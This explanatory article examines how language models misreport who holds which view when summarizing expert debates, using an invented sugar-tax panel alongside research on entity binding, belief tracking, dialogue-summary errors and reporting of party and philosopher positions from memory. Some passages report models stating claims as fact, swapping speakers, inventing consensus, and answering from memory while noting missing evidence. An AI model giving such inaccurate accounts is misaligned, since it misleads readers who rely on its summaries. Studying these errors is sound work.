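# How accurately language models report who believes what in expert disagreements

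## What an accurate summary of a disagreement keeps

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and use them to produce new text. People often ask them to summarize disagreements among experts. A student might ask what economists think of the minimum wage, or a civil servant might paste in the transcript of a hearing. The summary can be wrong about the subject, and it can also be wrong about who holds which view, how firmly, and how many others agree. Most research on the second kind of error deals with parliamentary debates, chats, opinion articles and public consultations. It covers expert debates less often, so its numbers may not apply to them.

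### How a model writes a summary

A language model writes a summary one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible continuation from its input and the text it has produced so far, then picks one of the likely ones. It chooses speakers' names the same way, and a sentence can read as smoothly with the wrong name as with the right one.

Researchers call this kind of summarizing abstractive because the model rephrases and condenses the source, while older "extractive" systems copied sentences from it. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on testing summaries with questions and answers, found that factual errors became more frequent as summaries copied less. *Towards Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed two possible causes. The model may fail to capture the gist of the source, or it may rely too heavily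 on general word patterns and produce fluent wording that does not fit. Both papers studied models that are now old, but the task has not changed.

Conversations add another difficulty. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, a study of errors in dialogue summaries, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) point out that speakers talk in the first and second person over many turns, while a summary retells everything in the third person and in a new order. A transcript usually gives the speaker's name in the margin rather than in the sentence itself, so anyone who uses the sentence elsewhere has to add the name.

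Where the model gets its material also matters, and there are three common cases. In the simplest, the user supplies the text, such as a paper or a transcript, and a reader can check the summary against it line by line. In the second, the model writes from documents that a search tool fetches, and the summary can miss a position because the search found no one who holds it. In the third, the model relies only on what it learned in training, so the reader has no source text to check against and has to find out independently what each expert has said or published.

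A model that does well in one setting may do poorly in another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models separately on supplied documents, search and memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36% with supplied documents and 57% from memory, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% with documents and 31% from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on search and 13 points higher on memory, but 5 points lower on supplied documents. These models have since had successors. The tests also differ in difficulty (the designers kept only memory questions that were hard for several open models), and they measure factual accuracy in general, with no separate score for attributing views to the right people. Still, the uneven scores are a good reason not to assume that a model's error rate in one setting applies in another.

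### Positions, holders and attributions

In an invented example, four experts discuss whether a sugar tax reduces obesity. Adeyemi says it does, substantially. Brandt says the tax cuts purchases of sugary drinks, but nobody has shown that it cuts obesity. Chen thinks the evidence is too weak to tell. Duarte says the tax does not reduce obesity.

A *position* is what someone holds on a question, including its scope, its strength and any conditions. The *holder* is the person, group or document whose position it is. Brandt's position shows why the definition includes scope and strength. If a summary omits the part about obesity, Brandt sounds like a supporter of the tax. If it omits the part about purchases instead, Brandt's position looks almost the same as Chen's. Changing "nobody has shown it" to "it does not" turns Brandt's position into Duarte's.

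An *attribution* is a statement that a person or group holds a position. Pareti (2016) divides each attribution in *PARC 3.0*, a collection of about 20,000 for language research, into a source, a cue and a content. In "Duarte denies that the tax reduces obesity", the source is Duarte, the cue is "denies", and the content is the claim about the tax. The cue conveys much of the position's strength, so changing that one word to "doubts" would attribute a weaker position to Duarte.

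Paraphrasing a report of someone's belief also requires unusual care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong and does not know that Superman is Clark Kent. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" are true or false together, since both names belong to one man, yet it seems false that Lois believes Clark Kent is strong. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this, but a summary can misreport a belief in the same way, by replacing one term with another for the same thing. Suppose that sugary drinks were the largest source of sugar for teenagers. Rewriting Brandt's claim as one about "the largest source of sugar for teenagers" would attribute to Brandt a view about teenagers that Brandt may never have formed.

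Naming who holds a view is different from citing a source for it. Wikipedia's guideline on citing sources distinguishes in-text attribution, which names the holder in the sentence, from an inline citation, which is usually a footnote number after the sentence. In one of its examples, "John Rawls argues that" introduces the claim that fair decisions require people to reason as if behind a veil of ignorance. Those words present the claim as one philosopher's view, whereas a footnote alone would make it read as fact. Under the guideline, a biased opinion needs both the name and the footnote.

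This distinction is easy to miss in research on language models, where "attribution" often means support by a source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a sentence *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The sentence "A sugar tax substantially reduces obesity", with a link to Adeyemi's turn in the transcript, passes this test because Adeyemi makes that claim there, but the sentence leaves out who holds the view. Conversely, "Adeyemi holds that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity", without a link, names the holder but gives the reader no quick way to check.

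### Faithfulness and coverage

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source text supports everything in a summary. *Coverage* is the share of the source's positions, or of their holders, that the summary includes. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, turned both into simple fractions for political articles, where the task was to summarize one side's case from documents by two opposing sides. Let *K* be the number of key points in that side's documents, *g* the number of those points that the summary includes, and *b* the number of points in the summary that the documents do not support or that belong to the other side. Then:

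coverage = *g* / *K*

faithfulness = *g* / (*g* + *b*)

The same arithmetic works for the sugar-tax debate, where each of the four experts has one key point, so *K* is 4. A summary that gives only Adeyemi's and Duarte's views, both correctly, has a coverage of 2/4 and a faithfulness of 2/2. A summarizer can therefore get perfect faithfulness by leaving out anything difficult.

When scoring a summary of a disagreement, it only makes sense to count each pair of holder and opinion as a key point. Suppose a summary of four opinions swaps the names of Chen and Duarte and is otherwise correct. If the key points are the opinions alone, the summary gets full marks for coverage and faithfulness because all four opinions are present. Scoring by pairs gives it 2/4 on both measures because two opinions are attributed to the wrong person.

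### Five errors

A faithful summary of the invented debate could run as follows:

> Adeyemi holds that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity, and Duarte holds that it does not. Brandt holds that the tax cuts purchases of sugary drinks but says nobody has shown that it reduces obesity. Chen thinks the evidence is too weak to tell.

Each summary in the table below contains one main error.

| Error | Flawed summary of the invented debate |
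|---|---|
| Misattribution | Adeyemi holds that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity. Brandt holds that it cuts purchases of sugary drinks but that nobody has shown it to cut obesity. Chen holds that it does not reduce obesity, and Duarte considers the evidence too weak to tell. |
| Unattributed assertion | A sugar tax substantially reduces obesity. Duarte disagrees, Chen considers the evidence too weak to tell, and Brandt holds that the tax cuts purchases of sugary drinks but that nobody has shown it to cut obesity. |
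| Omission | Adeyemi holds that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity, and Duarte that it does not. Chen considers the evidence too weak to tell. |
| Merging | Adeyemi holds that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity. Brandt, Chen and Duarte are sceptical. |
| Invented consensus | The four experts agree that a sugar tax cuts purchases of sugary drinks, and differ only over how far it reduces obesity. |

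*Misattribution* means assigning a position to someone who does not hold it. The swap in the table is easy to miss because neither Chen nor Duarte endorses the tax. Ramnath and colleagues list this error as speaker misattribution, and *What Are They Talking About?* (2025), a benchmark for summaries of discussions, lists it as opinion misattribution.

An *unattributed assertion* restates someone's claim as fact without saying who holds it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this error when they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM about news articles, legal documents and academic papers on the proposed US ban of TikTok. A senator's opinion from a hearing was presented as an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Sometimes the tools hedged with a phrase like "is seen as", which still doesn't identify who holds the view. Ramnath and colleagues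 call the error viewpoint distortion, and annotators found it in about a fifth of the summaries they checked. The paper treats it as tolerable when little is at stake. The error is more serious in a dispute among experts, because it presents one side's claim as settled. In the table's version, Duarte appears to be disputing a fact rather than disagreeing with Adeyemi.

*Omission* is harder to define, since every summary leaves things out. Ramnath and colleagues use one threshold that counts an omission when a summary fails to mention a whole turn of the conversation, and another, which they call extremely harsh, that counts one when even a single detail is missing. For a disagreement, a threshold between these seems right. A summary can leave out an expert's anecdotes but not a distinct position on the question. The flawed version leaves out Brandt, whose view is the only one that separates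 what people buy from what they weigh.

*Merging* means reporting two or more different positions as one. A careful reader can miss the error because the word "sceptical" fits Brandt, Chen and Duarte well enough. But a large, well-run trial that found a clear drop in obesity would contradict Duarte, while giving Brandt and Chen the evidence they lack.

*Invented consensus* means reporting agreement that the sources, or the field, do not show. Only Brandt mentioned purchases, but the flawed summary counts the other three's silence as agreement. Its phrase "how far it reduces obesity" also implies that the tax reduces obesity, which Duarte denies.

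The taxonomy in *DIAL-SUMMER* has no separate category for merging camps or inventing consensus. A grader would have to classify these errors under broader headings, such as a changed meaning or a remark that nobody made. The categories are probably missing because the taxonomy is based on conversations between one human and one AI assistant, which have no camps to merge.

### True sentences, wrong debate

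Suppose Adeyemi is right that a sugar tax substantially reduces obesity. The opening sentence of the unattributed assertion would then be true, and a fact-checker would pass it. But a reader who wanted to know what the experts think would still wrongly conclude that they agree.

The truth of "the tax reduces obesity" depends on what the tax does, while the truth of "Adeyemi holds that the tax reduces obesity" depends on what Adeyemi believes. Adeyemi and Duarte cannot both be right, so a faithful summary of their debate has to report at least one false opinion, though each attribution is still true. A summarizer that removed every false claim would have to leave out at least one of the two experts' views.

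True attributions can also mislead. Every statement in the omission example is true, but a reader would still wrongly conclude that the debate had only three positions. A summary can even leave out the experts and their disagreement entirely while every sentence in it is true ("Several governments tax sugary drinks. Obesity has many causes."). Checking sentences one at a time will not reveal these omissions, so someone has to list the positions in the source and who holds them, then look for each in the summary.

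### The standard for human writers

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have had written rules for this problem since 2001. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger criticizes much of the current neutrality policy but endorses its core, including the line that Wikipedia "aims to describe disputes, but not engage in them". Under that policy, editors name in the text whoever holds an opinion, do not present seriously contested claims as facts, and state uncontested facts without naming anyone. According to the guideline on citing sources, crediting *The New York Times* with the news that the sun will set in the west tonight makes common knowledge look like one newspaper's discovery.

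Editors must also give each view due weight, which means space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its popularity among the public or editors. They usually leave out the views of tiny minorities. Naming who holds each view does not ensure due weight. The citing guideline gives the example of a sentence in which Charles Darwin says that humans evolved and one John Smith writes that they came in pods from Mars. Both attributions are correct, but the sentence still suggests that the two views have similar support. This is *false balance*, the presentation of a settled question as an open dispute, and people disagree about when the charge is fair. Editors may write that most scholars hold a view only if a reliable source directly states this.

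These rules depend on people judging which sources are reliable. In June 2026 a working group proposed a short neutrality standard for Wikipedia's editions in all languages. Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, noted that the English policy already contains everything in the proposed standard. One commenter replied that there is no neutral point of view and that building consensus often ends in a vote.

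Due weight is also different from faithfulness to a transcript. If the four invented experts sat on one panel, a faithful summary of the panel would present Duarte's position as one of four. But readers couldn't tell from the transcript whether a quarter of the field agrees with Duarte, so a summary that began "Experts are divided four ways" would need other sources to support it.

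## Claims given to the wrong person or stated as fact

In a transcript, a key claim may come several sentences after the speaker's name. A model summarizing the debate has to connect the two as it processes the transcript, then recover that connection when it writes. It misattributes the claim if it recovers the wrong name, or states it as fact if it leaves the name out.

### How a model links a name to a claim

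A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, or vector, and revises that vector in dozens of layers. In each layer, a process called attention copies information only from the vectors of earlier words into those of later ones. By the end of the transcript, these vectors hold everything the model has computed about who said what. Researchers can find out how the model stores this information by changing a vector partway through the computation and seeing how the answer changes.

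Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts in which, say, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob's city is Bangkok and not Paris, a model has to keep Bob together with Thailand. The experiments showed that it does so by adding matching tags, which the paper calls binding IDs, to the two vectors. For the *k*-th pair in the text:

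vector of the name = *f*(name) + *b*(*k*)

vector of the country = *g*(country) + *c*(*k*)

The terms *f* and *g* represent the words, and *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) are the tags. Alice and France carry the tags for pair 1, and Bob and Thailand carry the tags for pair 2. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped only the tags on the two countries in Meta's LLaMA 30B, adding *c*(2) − *c*(1) to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the tags on the names, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

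Errors can also occur when tags are too close together. When the researchers replaced the second pair's tags, the model answered reliably as long as the new tags were far from the first pair's. With nearby tags, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. The researchers produced this closeness artificially, so the result does not show that two experts with similar views end up with similar tags. It does show that a mix-up inside the model could leave both claims intact but match them to names at random.

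The account of one tag per claim may not hold for an expert's whole position, which takes at least a clause rather than one word like a country. One task in the study had longer attributes, and its tags were less reusable. When moved into a three-pair version of the country task, they gave 47% accuracy, compared with 71% to 87% for tags from three other tasks and 33% for guessing.

Reporting a debate also means keeping one person's beliefs apart from another's and from the facts. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this with very short stories. In a typical one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer that Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and that what Carla believes about the bottle is unknown. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the researchers traced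 the answer about the cup through four steps:

1. The model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup into the vector for "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks reach the end of the prompt, where attention matches them with the marks at "coffee". This retrieves only the information that the answer is the second drink.
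4. A further match retrieves the word "coffee" itself.

An odd result supports the third step. The researchers ran another story with the order reversed, where the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the end of that prompt into the original story. Copying it in a late layer made the model answer "tea", but copying it in a middle layer made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The middle-layer vector evidently represented "first drink" but not the word "tea", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

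If the text says that Carla can watch Bob, a further lookup adds Bob's actions to Carla's beliefs. That makes sense in a story about drinks, but on a panel Duarte hears everything Adeyemi says and still disagrees. The researchers used only stories that the model already answered correctly, so the study explains how the link works in those cases but gives no error rate.

With more people, order of mention becomes less reliable. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on lists of pairs, such as who loves which food. In lists of twenty, the models relied on a pair's position for pairs near the start or end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of the behaviour of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the position signal did not clearly separate a pair from its neighbours. The models compensated by finding the pair that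 contains the word in the question, or by following a direct pointer to the answer.

The order of words within a pair also matters. Attention only copies information forwards, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector for "tea" can contain information about Tim, but not the other way round. Finding the pair by its contents therefore works for "What does Tim love?" but not for "Who loves tea?", which needs the direct pointer. Transcripts also put the name before the claim. A summarizer has to find the claim from the name to complete a sentence that begins "Duarte holds that", and the name from the claim to complete one that ends "according to". It would be worth testing whether summarizers make more mistakes in sentences that end with the name.

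### Where the link goes wrong

Some misattributions are already in the transcript. Meeting software splits a recording into segments and assigns each one to a voice. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded meeting in which Google's speech recognition ran four turns by three people together. The software then credited all four turns, including an offer to explain some code and a question about that code, to the person who had said only "Yeah".

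He and colleagues built a system that shows participants a running summary and lets them correct it ("it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa"). In a test on recorded meetings, with a language model simulating the participants, the system reduced speaker errors by 53%. They also noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o could make subtle mistakes when it summarized a correct transcript. A reader who checks a summary against the transcript can catch the summarizer's mistakes but not the recording software's.

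Even with correct labels, a model can easily mix up speakers with similar views, such as Chen and Duarte in the sugar-tax debate. Knowledge about the speakers can make errors more likely. Suppose Brandt worked for a drinks company. The model's training data includes many texts in which drinks companies oppose sugar taxes, so the most probable continuation after Brandt's name might be Duarte's flat denial, whatever Brandt said in the transcript.

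Pronouns can also lead a summarizer to misreport who believes what. Suppose Chen says, "You're right about purchases, but we still can't tell about weight." "You" means Brandt, who raised the subject of purchases, but Adeyemi may have been the last to speak. If the summarizer picks Adeyemi, Chen appears to agree with the wrong expert. "We" could mean Chen's research team, the whole field or the panel. Reading it as the panel would turn one person's doubt into a joint conclusion.

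Critics also tend to state a view before they reject it. Duarte might say, "The tax makes sugary drinks dearer, people buy fewer of them, and they lose weight. It's a lovely story." The first sentence states Adeyemi's position without naming Adeyemi, and only the second shows that Duarte rejects it. A summarizer that attributes everything in the turn to the speaker would report that Duarte supports the tax. An automatic check that compares the summary with the turn could easily miss this error, since Duarte did say the words.

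Judges usually set out both sides' arguments before they rule, so a summary that takes a sentence from the wrong part of a judgment can report the losing side's argument as the law. Research papers have the same structure when they describe a rival theory in order to refute it.

Nested reports add a second name. "Brandt says Duarte denies it" contains two attributions, one inside the other. Brandt's remark is good evidence of what Brandt said, and weaker evidence of what Duarte thinks. Shortening the sentence can go wrong in several ways:

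| Shortened version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Duarte denies that the tax reduces obesity. | The reader no longer knows that this is Brandt's account of Duarte. |
| Brandt denies that the tax reduces obesity. | Brandt receives a view that Brandt only reported. |
| The tax does not reduce obesity. | Both names are gone, and a reported denial has become a fact. |

The first of these happens to be true, because Duarte does deny it. But if Brandt had misunderstood Duarte, the summary would have presented Brandt's mistake as Duarte's position.

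*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models can separate belief, knowledge and fact, included an easier test of nesting than this, using sentences in which James knows that Mary knows something. In the later published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), recent models did well on these questions, although their reasoning was inconsistent. But a model could drop either name, or both, and still be right. If James knows that Mary knows that the tax reduces obesity, then Mary knows it, James can infer it, and it is true. With "says" and "denies", dropping names produces the errors in the table, so a good score on nested knowledge is weak evidence that a model can report what one expert says about another.

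### When the name disappears

To avoid stating someone's belief as fact, a model first has to distinguish "Adeyemi believes that the tax reduces obesity" from "the tax reduces obesity". Most of the test by Suzgun and colleagues is about this distinction. In one kind of question, a person believes a claim, and the model has to say whether the person believes it. The correct answer is yes whether the claim is true or false. The published version tested 24 models on 13,000 questions across 13 tasks.

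The models were much more accurate about the beliefs of a third person, such as James, than about the user's. When the belief was false, newer models were right 95% of the time about third persons and 62.6% of the time about the user. Older models were right 79% and 52.5% of the time. According to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), newer models lost 1.6% in accuracy when a third person's belief was false instead of true, while older ones lost 15.5%. When the user's own belief was false instead of true, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%.

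The third-person scores are more relevant to summaries of named experts, and they are encouraging. A newer model asked directly whether Adeyemi holds a certain view is unlikely to answer no merely because the view is false. The first-person scores matter more to someone who pastes in their own argument for a summary, since the model may correct the argument instead of reporting it. Transcripts fall somewhere between the two, because the speakers say "I believe" and only the labels identify them as third persons.

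When a model writes a summary, it can include or omit Adeyemi's name in each sentence about her claims. "A sugar tax reduces obesity" is shorter than "Adeyemi holds that a sugar tax reduces obesity", and a prompt that asks for a concise summary favours the shorter version. A model could therefore score 100% on the test by Suzgun and colleagues, which asks directly what a person believes, and still state people's claims without attribution in a summary.

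A sentence can name who holds a claim and still present it as fact, because some verbs imply that the claim is true. "Adeyemi points out that the tax reduces obesity" implies that the tax does reduce obesity. "Knows", "shows" and "realizes" also imply truth, while "thinks", "says" and "argues" don't. Suzgun and colleagues found that most models did not firmly grasp that "knows" implies truth. If they handle other verbs just as loosely, they may use "points out" and "argues" interchangeably.

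Verbs that leave open whether a belief is true can also suggest that it is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with freely available weights on stories about what a character knows. Both the models and human readers were more likely to attribute a false belief to John if the text began "John thinks" than if it described where John looked. The effect in humans was within the range of the effects in models. A summary that says "Adeyemi has shown that the tax works, while Duarte thinks it does not" gives each position to the right person, but "has shown" presents Adeyemi's position as fact and "thinks" can make Duarte's sound doubtful.

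### How often summaries of chats contain these errors

Ramnath and colleagues counted both errors in summaries that a model wrote without being prompted to make mistakes. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each with at least four turns, from a public Anthropic dataset. Two trained annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. They removed eight poor examples, leaving 192 summaries.

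The annotators looked for ten types of error. Five concern whole turns: turns in the wrong order, an omitted turn, swapped speakers, an assumption about a speaker's identity (such as gender), and a speaker's claim narrated as fact. The other five concern details within a turn. A summary can wrongly link two details, change the meaning of a remark, add a remark that nobody made, add an explanation of its own, or leave out a detail.

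Of the 192 summaries, 40 (20.8%) stated a speaker's claim as fact, typically in one sentence each. This affected roughly one in twenty of the 835 sentences in the summaries. The error tended to come at the start, where people often explained why they were asking. For example, if someone says they are planning a party and want recipes, the summary may state that they are planning a party, although nobody has checked.

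The figure is more striking because the researchers had told Llama to be faithful and to write about the two speakers in the active voice, and had included two example summaries in the prompt that did so. These instructions should have kept the speakers in most sentences.

Some of the errors are debatable, however. When the assistant says it is looking up a recipe, a summary that says the assistant "began looking up a recipe" counts as an error, because the assistant may not have done so. Ramnath and colleagues call this type of error subjective and exclude it from their total for hallucinations (content that the conversation does not support). They note that an earlier study of dialogue summaries did not count it as an error. They would apply the stricter standard to a conversation between a bank and its customer, and a dispute among experts seems closer to that than to a recipe search.

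In 24% of summaries, at least one hallucination involved whole turns. These hallucinations were turns in the wrong order or swapped speakers, as the third type in this group, assumptions about identity, never occurred. Swapped speakers therefore appeared in at most 24% of summaries, and were most common in the middle of the summary. Hallucinations within turns were more frequent, appearing in 62% of summaries, and 70.3% had at least one hallucination of either kind.

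These numbers come from chats between two speakers labelled "Human" and "Assistant", who took turns, mostly with one asking and the other answering. The content alone usually shows who is speaking when someone asks for a recipe, but not when four economists talk on a panel, so a summarizer may swap speakers more often there. It is harder to predict how often a model would state experts' claims as fact. Those claims are more likely than plans for a party to look like opinions, which might prompt the model to keep the name, but there are also far more of them to attribute.

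Ramnath and colleagues then gave four models the conversations and summaries, with a definition and examples of each error, and had them look for each one. The table shows each model's *balanced accuracy* for whole summaries, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries it flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Random guessing scores about 50%.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
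|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped speakers | 71% | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Claim narrated as fact | 78% | 57% | 52% | 57% |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78% | 73% | 73% | 54% |
| Missed turn | 83% | 60% | 64% | 55% |
| Details wrongly linked | 69% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Changed meaning | 55% | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| Remark nobody made | 63% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Added explanation | 73% | 73% | 64% | 64% |

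GPT-5's score of 71% for detecting swapped speakers is less useful than it sounds. Suppose it did equally well on both halves of the measure, catching 71% of the faulty summaries and passing 71% of the correct ones. Even if as many as 24% of summaries had swapped speakers, most of its warnings would be false alarms, because correct summaries would still be much more common than faulty ones.

As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57% on whole summaries with claims narrated as fact, but 76% on individual sentences. False alarms probably explain much of the gap, because a whole summary counts as flagged if the judge flags any sentence in it. A judge that wrongly flagged one in five sound sentences would flag about 59% of sound four-sentence summaries.

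All four judge models performed close to chance at detecting changes in meaning, a category that includes exaggeration. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept changes that the human annotators did not. Changing Brandt's "nobody has shown it" to Duarte's "it does not" would be such an error.

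## Positions reported from memory, without a source text

If someone asks a chatbot what Duarte thinks about sugar taxes without pasting in a transcript, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. Researchers can count errors in such answers only if they know independently what each person or group believes. They mostly rely on questionnaires that those people or groups filled in themselves, such as the ones German parties complete before an election, or on surveys of philosophers and economists.

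### What a model draws on

A model answering from memory has only the statistical patterns learned from its training text and cannot look up the original articles. If Adeyemi's name often appeared near arguments for sugar taxes, the model will give such arguments a high probability after the words "Adeyemi holds that". This usually works for people whose views many writers have described. But Adeyemi's name also appears near arguments she attacks, so the model can wrongly attribute those arguments to her.

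When a name is rare, the rest of the prompt matters more. If the user describes Duarte as an economist at a free-market institute, the model can fill in what such economists typically say about taxes. It may also follow the wording of the question. Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) tested WAHLWEISE, a German chatbot for voters, in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*. They asked which party most likely represented the values of the "Free National Socialists", a neo-Nazi group whose name they had misspelled. WAHLWEISE picked the FDP, a liberal centre-right party that has little in common with the group except the word "free" in its name, and cited the link between liberalism and "free thinking". The question encouraged a guess, and a nearly identical prompt got the right answer, that no party represented the group's values.

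If models work this way, they should report the views of obscure people less accurately than those of famous ones. They should also do worse on people who change their minds. If Adeyemi defended sugar taxes in fifty articles and then withdrew the claim in one, the fifty would dominate the training text, and the text would not include a withdrawal made after training ended. Models should also make more errors on people with untypical combinations of views, such as a free-market economist who supports sugar taxes, because the group's typical view would suggest the wrong answer. Researchers have tested this last prediction most directly. The evidence on obscure people is indirect, and the prediction about changed minds still rests mostly on argument.

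### Party positions with the evidence removed

Before German elections, the Federal Agency for Civic Education sends the parties 38 statements for a voting guide called the Wahl-O-Mat. Each party answers "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and can add a short justification. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, used these answers and their Dutch equivalent to test three models on the 2025 elections in both countries. The models normally received a party's name, a statement and a passage giving the party's position, but in one version of the test the researchers removed the passage.

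Without a source text, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined to give a position every time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash almost always said that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. In the German test, 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position.

These are good scores, but the conditions were favourable. The parties are among the most written-about organizations in their countries, and someone who knew only that a party was on the far right could guess many of its answers. The elections also took place near the end of the period covered by the models' training data, so the data may have included the questionnaires themselves. Reporting the positions of an economist with four papers and no public profile is much harder.

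Results for the BSW, the newest German party in the test, hint at how models treat less familiar people and groups. Claude and Qwen answered from memory less often for the BSW than for other parties, while Qwen did so most for Die Linke, a long-established left-wing party. Peters and colleagues suggest that strong associations with a party encourage a model to answer. If so, models would answer less often when they know less, which would be reassuring. But the BSW had justified only 17 of its 38 answers, so the comparison rests on few questions. It also covers only how often the models answered, not how often they were right.

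Peters and colleagues also warn that parties change their positions after a model's training ends, while the model keeps repeating the old ones. Their experiment did not test this. A test would need people or parties with documented reversals, and check whether models report the earlier view, the later one or the change itself. In a possibly related problem, the civil liberties group Liberties found that chatbots recommended parties that were not standing in Hungary's parliamentary elections, according to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*. The cause could be outdated training data or guessing.

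A politician can disagree with their own party. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) had six models respond to Wahl-O-Mat statements after a short description of a member of parliament. When the description was of Friedrich Merz, then the leader of the CDU/CSU group in parliament, the answers moved 8.7 percentage points closer to CDU/CSU positions. But the description also named Merz's party, which could account for the whole change. And because the study compared the answers with party positions, a model that correctly reported a politician's dissent would have scored lower than one that repeated the party's position.

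### The typical expert in place of the individual

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, come closest to testing whether models can report what individual experts think. They collected 277 professional philosophers' survey answers to up to 100 questions, on topics from the existence of God to the ethics of capital punishment. They then gave seven models each philosopher's profile, including specialism, interests, and where and when the philosopher earned a PhD, and had the models answer as that philosopher.

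The models' answers for different philosophers were too similar. On a typical question, the variance of the philosophers' real answers was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributed the same answer to every philosopher on ten of the questions.

The models also relied heavily on philosophers' specialisms when reporting their views. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. The difference averaged 69 points in the models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 linked specializing in the philosophy of biology with the view that a person's identity over time is biological, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect link. The larger survey reported no significant link between the two, and its strongest correlation between any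 specialism or background and any view was 0.29. Some stereotypes were accurate. About 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept theism, far more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this pattern.

A model can make these errors without having false information. Suppose it knows only that 60 of 100 specialists hold a view. If it makes its best guess for each specialist, it will be right 60 times but will report that all 100 agree. Best guesses can also exaggerate small differences between groups. If 55% of specialists and 45% of other philosophers held a view, the best guesses would assign it to every specialist and nobody else. Shi and Haupt set the models to always choose the most probable answer, which encourages these errors. Their results therefore show that a plausible guess about a specialist is a poor substitute for that person's view, but not how far the models'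 picture of the profession is wrong.

The study also examined which views go together. Among real philosophers, for example, those who think the mind is physical also tend to be atheists. Shi and Haupt calculated such correlations for every pair of questions, then compared the models' pattern with the philosophers'. A perfect match would score 1, and no model reached 0.16. The models tended to group questions by topic, while the philosophers' disagreements cut across topics.

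This supports the prediction about untypical combinations, but the score probably understates how well the models did. The real philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions. If they had skipped questions independently, only about ten of them would have answered both questions in any given pair, and a correlation based on ten people is mostly noise. Even a perfect model would have scored well below 1. The models answered between 36% and 70% of the questions, so they gave many philosophers positions they had never stated in the survey.

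Errors were largest on immortality, arguments for theism and politics, where a philosopher's personal convictions matter more than their training. They were smallest on whether other minds exist, which hardly any philosopher doubts. Summaries of disagreements mostly cover topics like the first three.

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) asked 15 models about 885 statements that a panel of prominent economists had already judged. The models had to answer as "an expert academic economist", so the study measures how well they guess the panel's most common answer, not how well they report any named economist's view. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched that answer on 65% of the statements, and the worst, xAI's Grok 4.1, on 45%. The models did worse where the economists disagreed.

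Two details of the study also apply to individuals. The economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1% of the time, and the models 0.1%. A model that softens every "strongly agree" to "agree" gets the direction of a position right but loses its strength. Also, 13 of the 15 models agreed with the panel's Nobel laureates more than with its other members, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to the larger share of the training text that discusses the laureates. The difference fits the prediction that famous people's positions are easier to report, but it is small, and nobody had asked the models to report the laureates' views.

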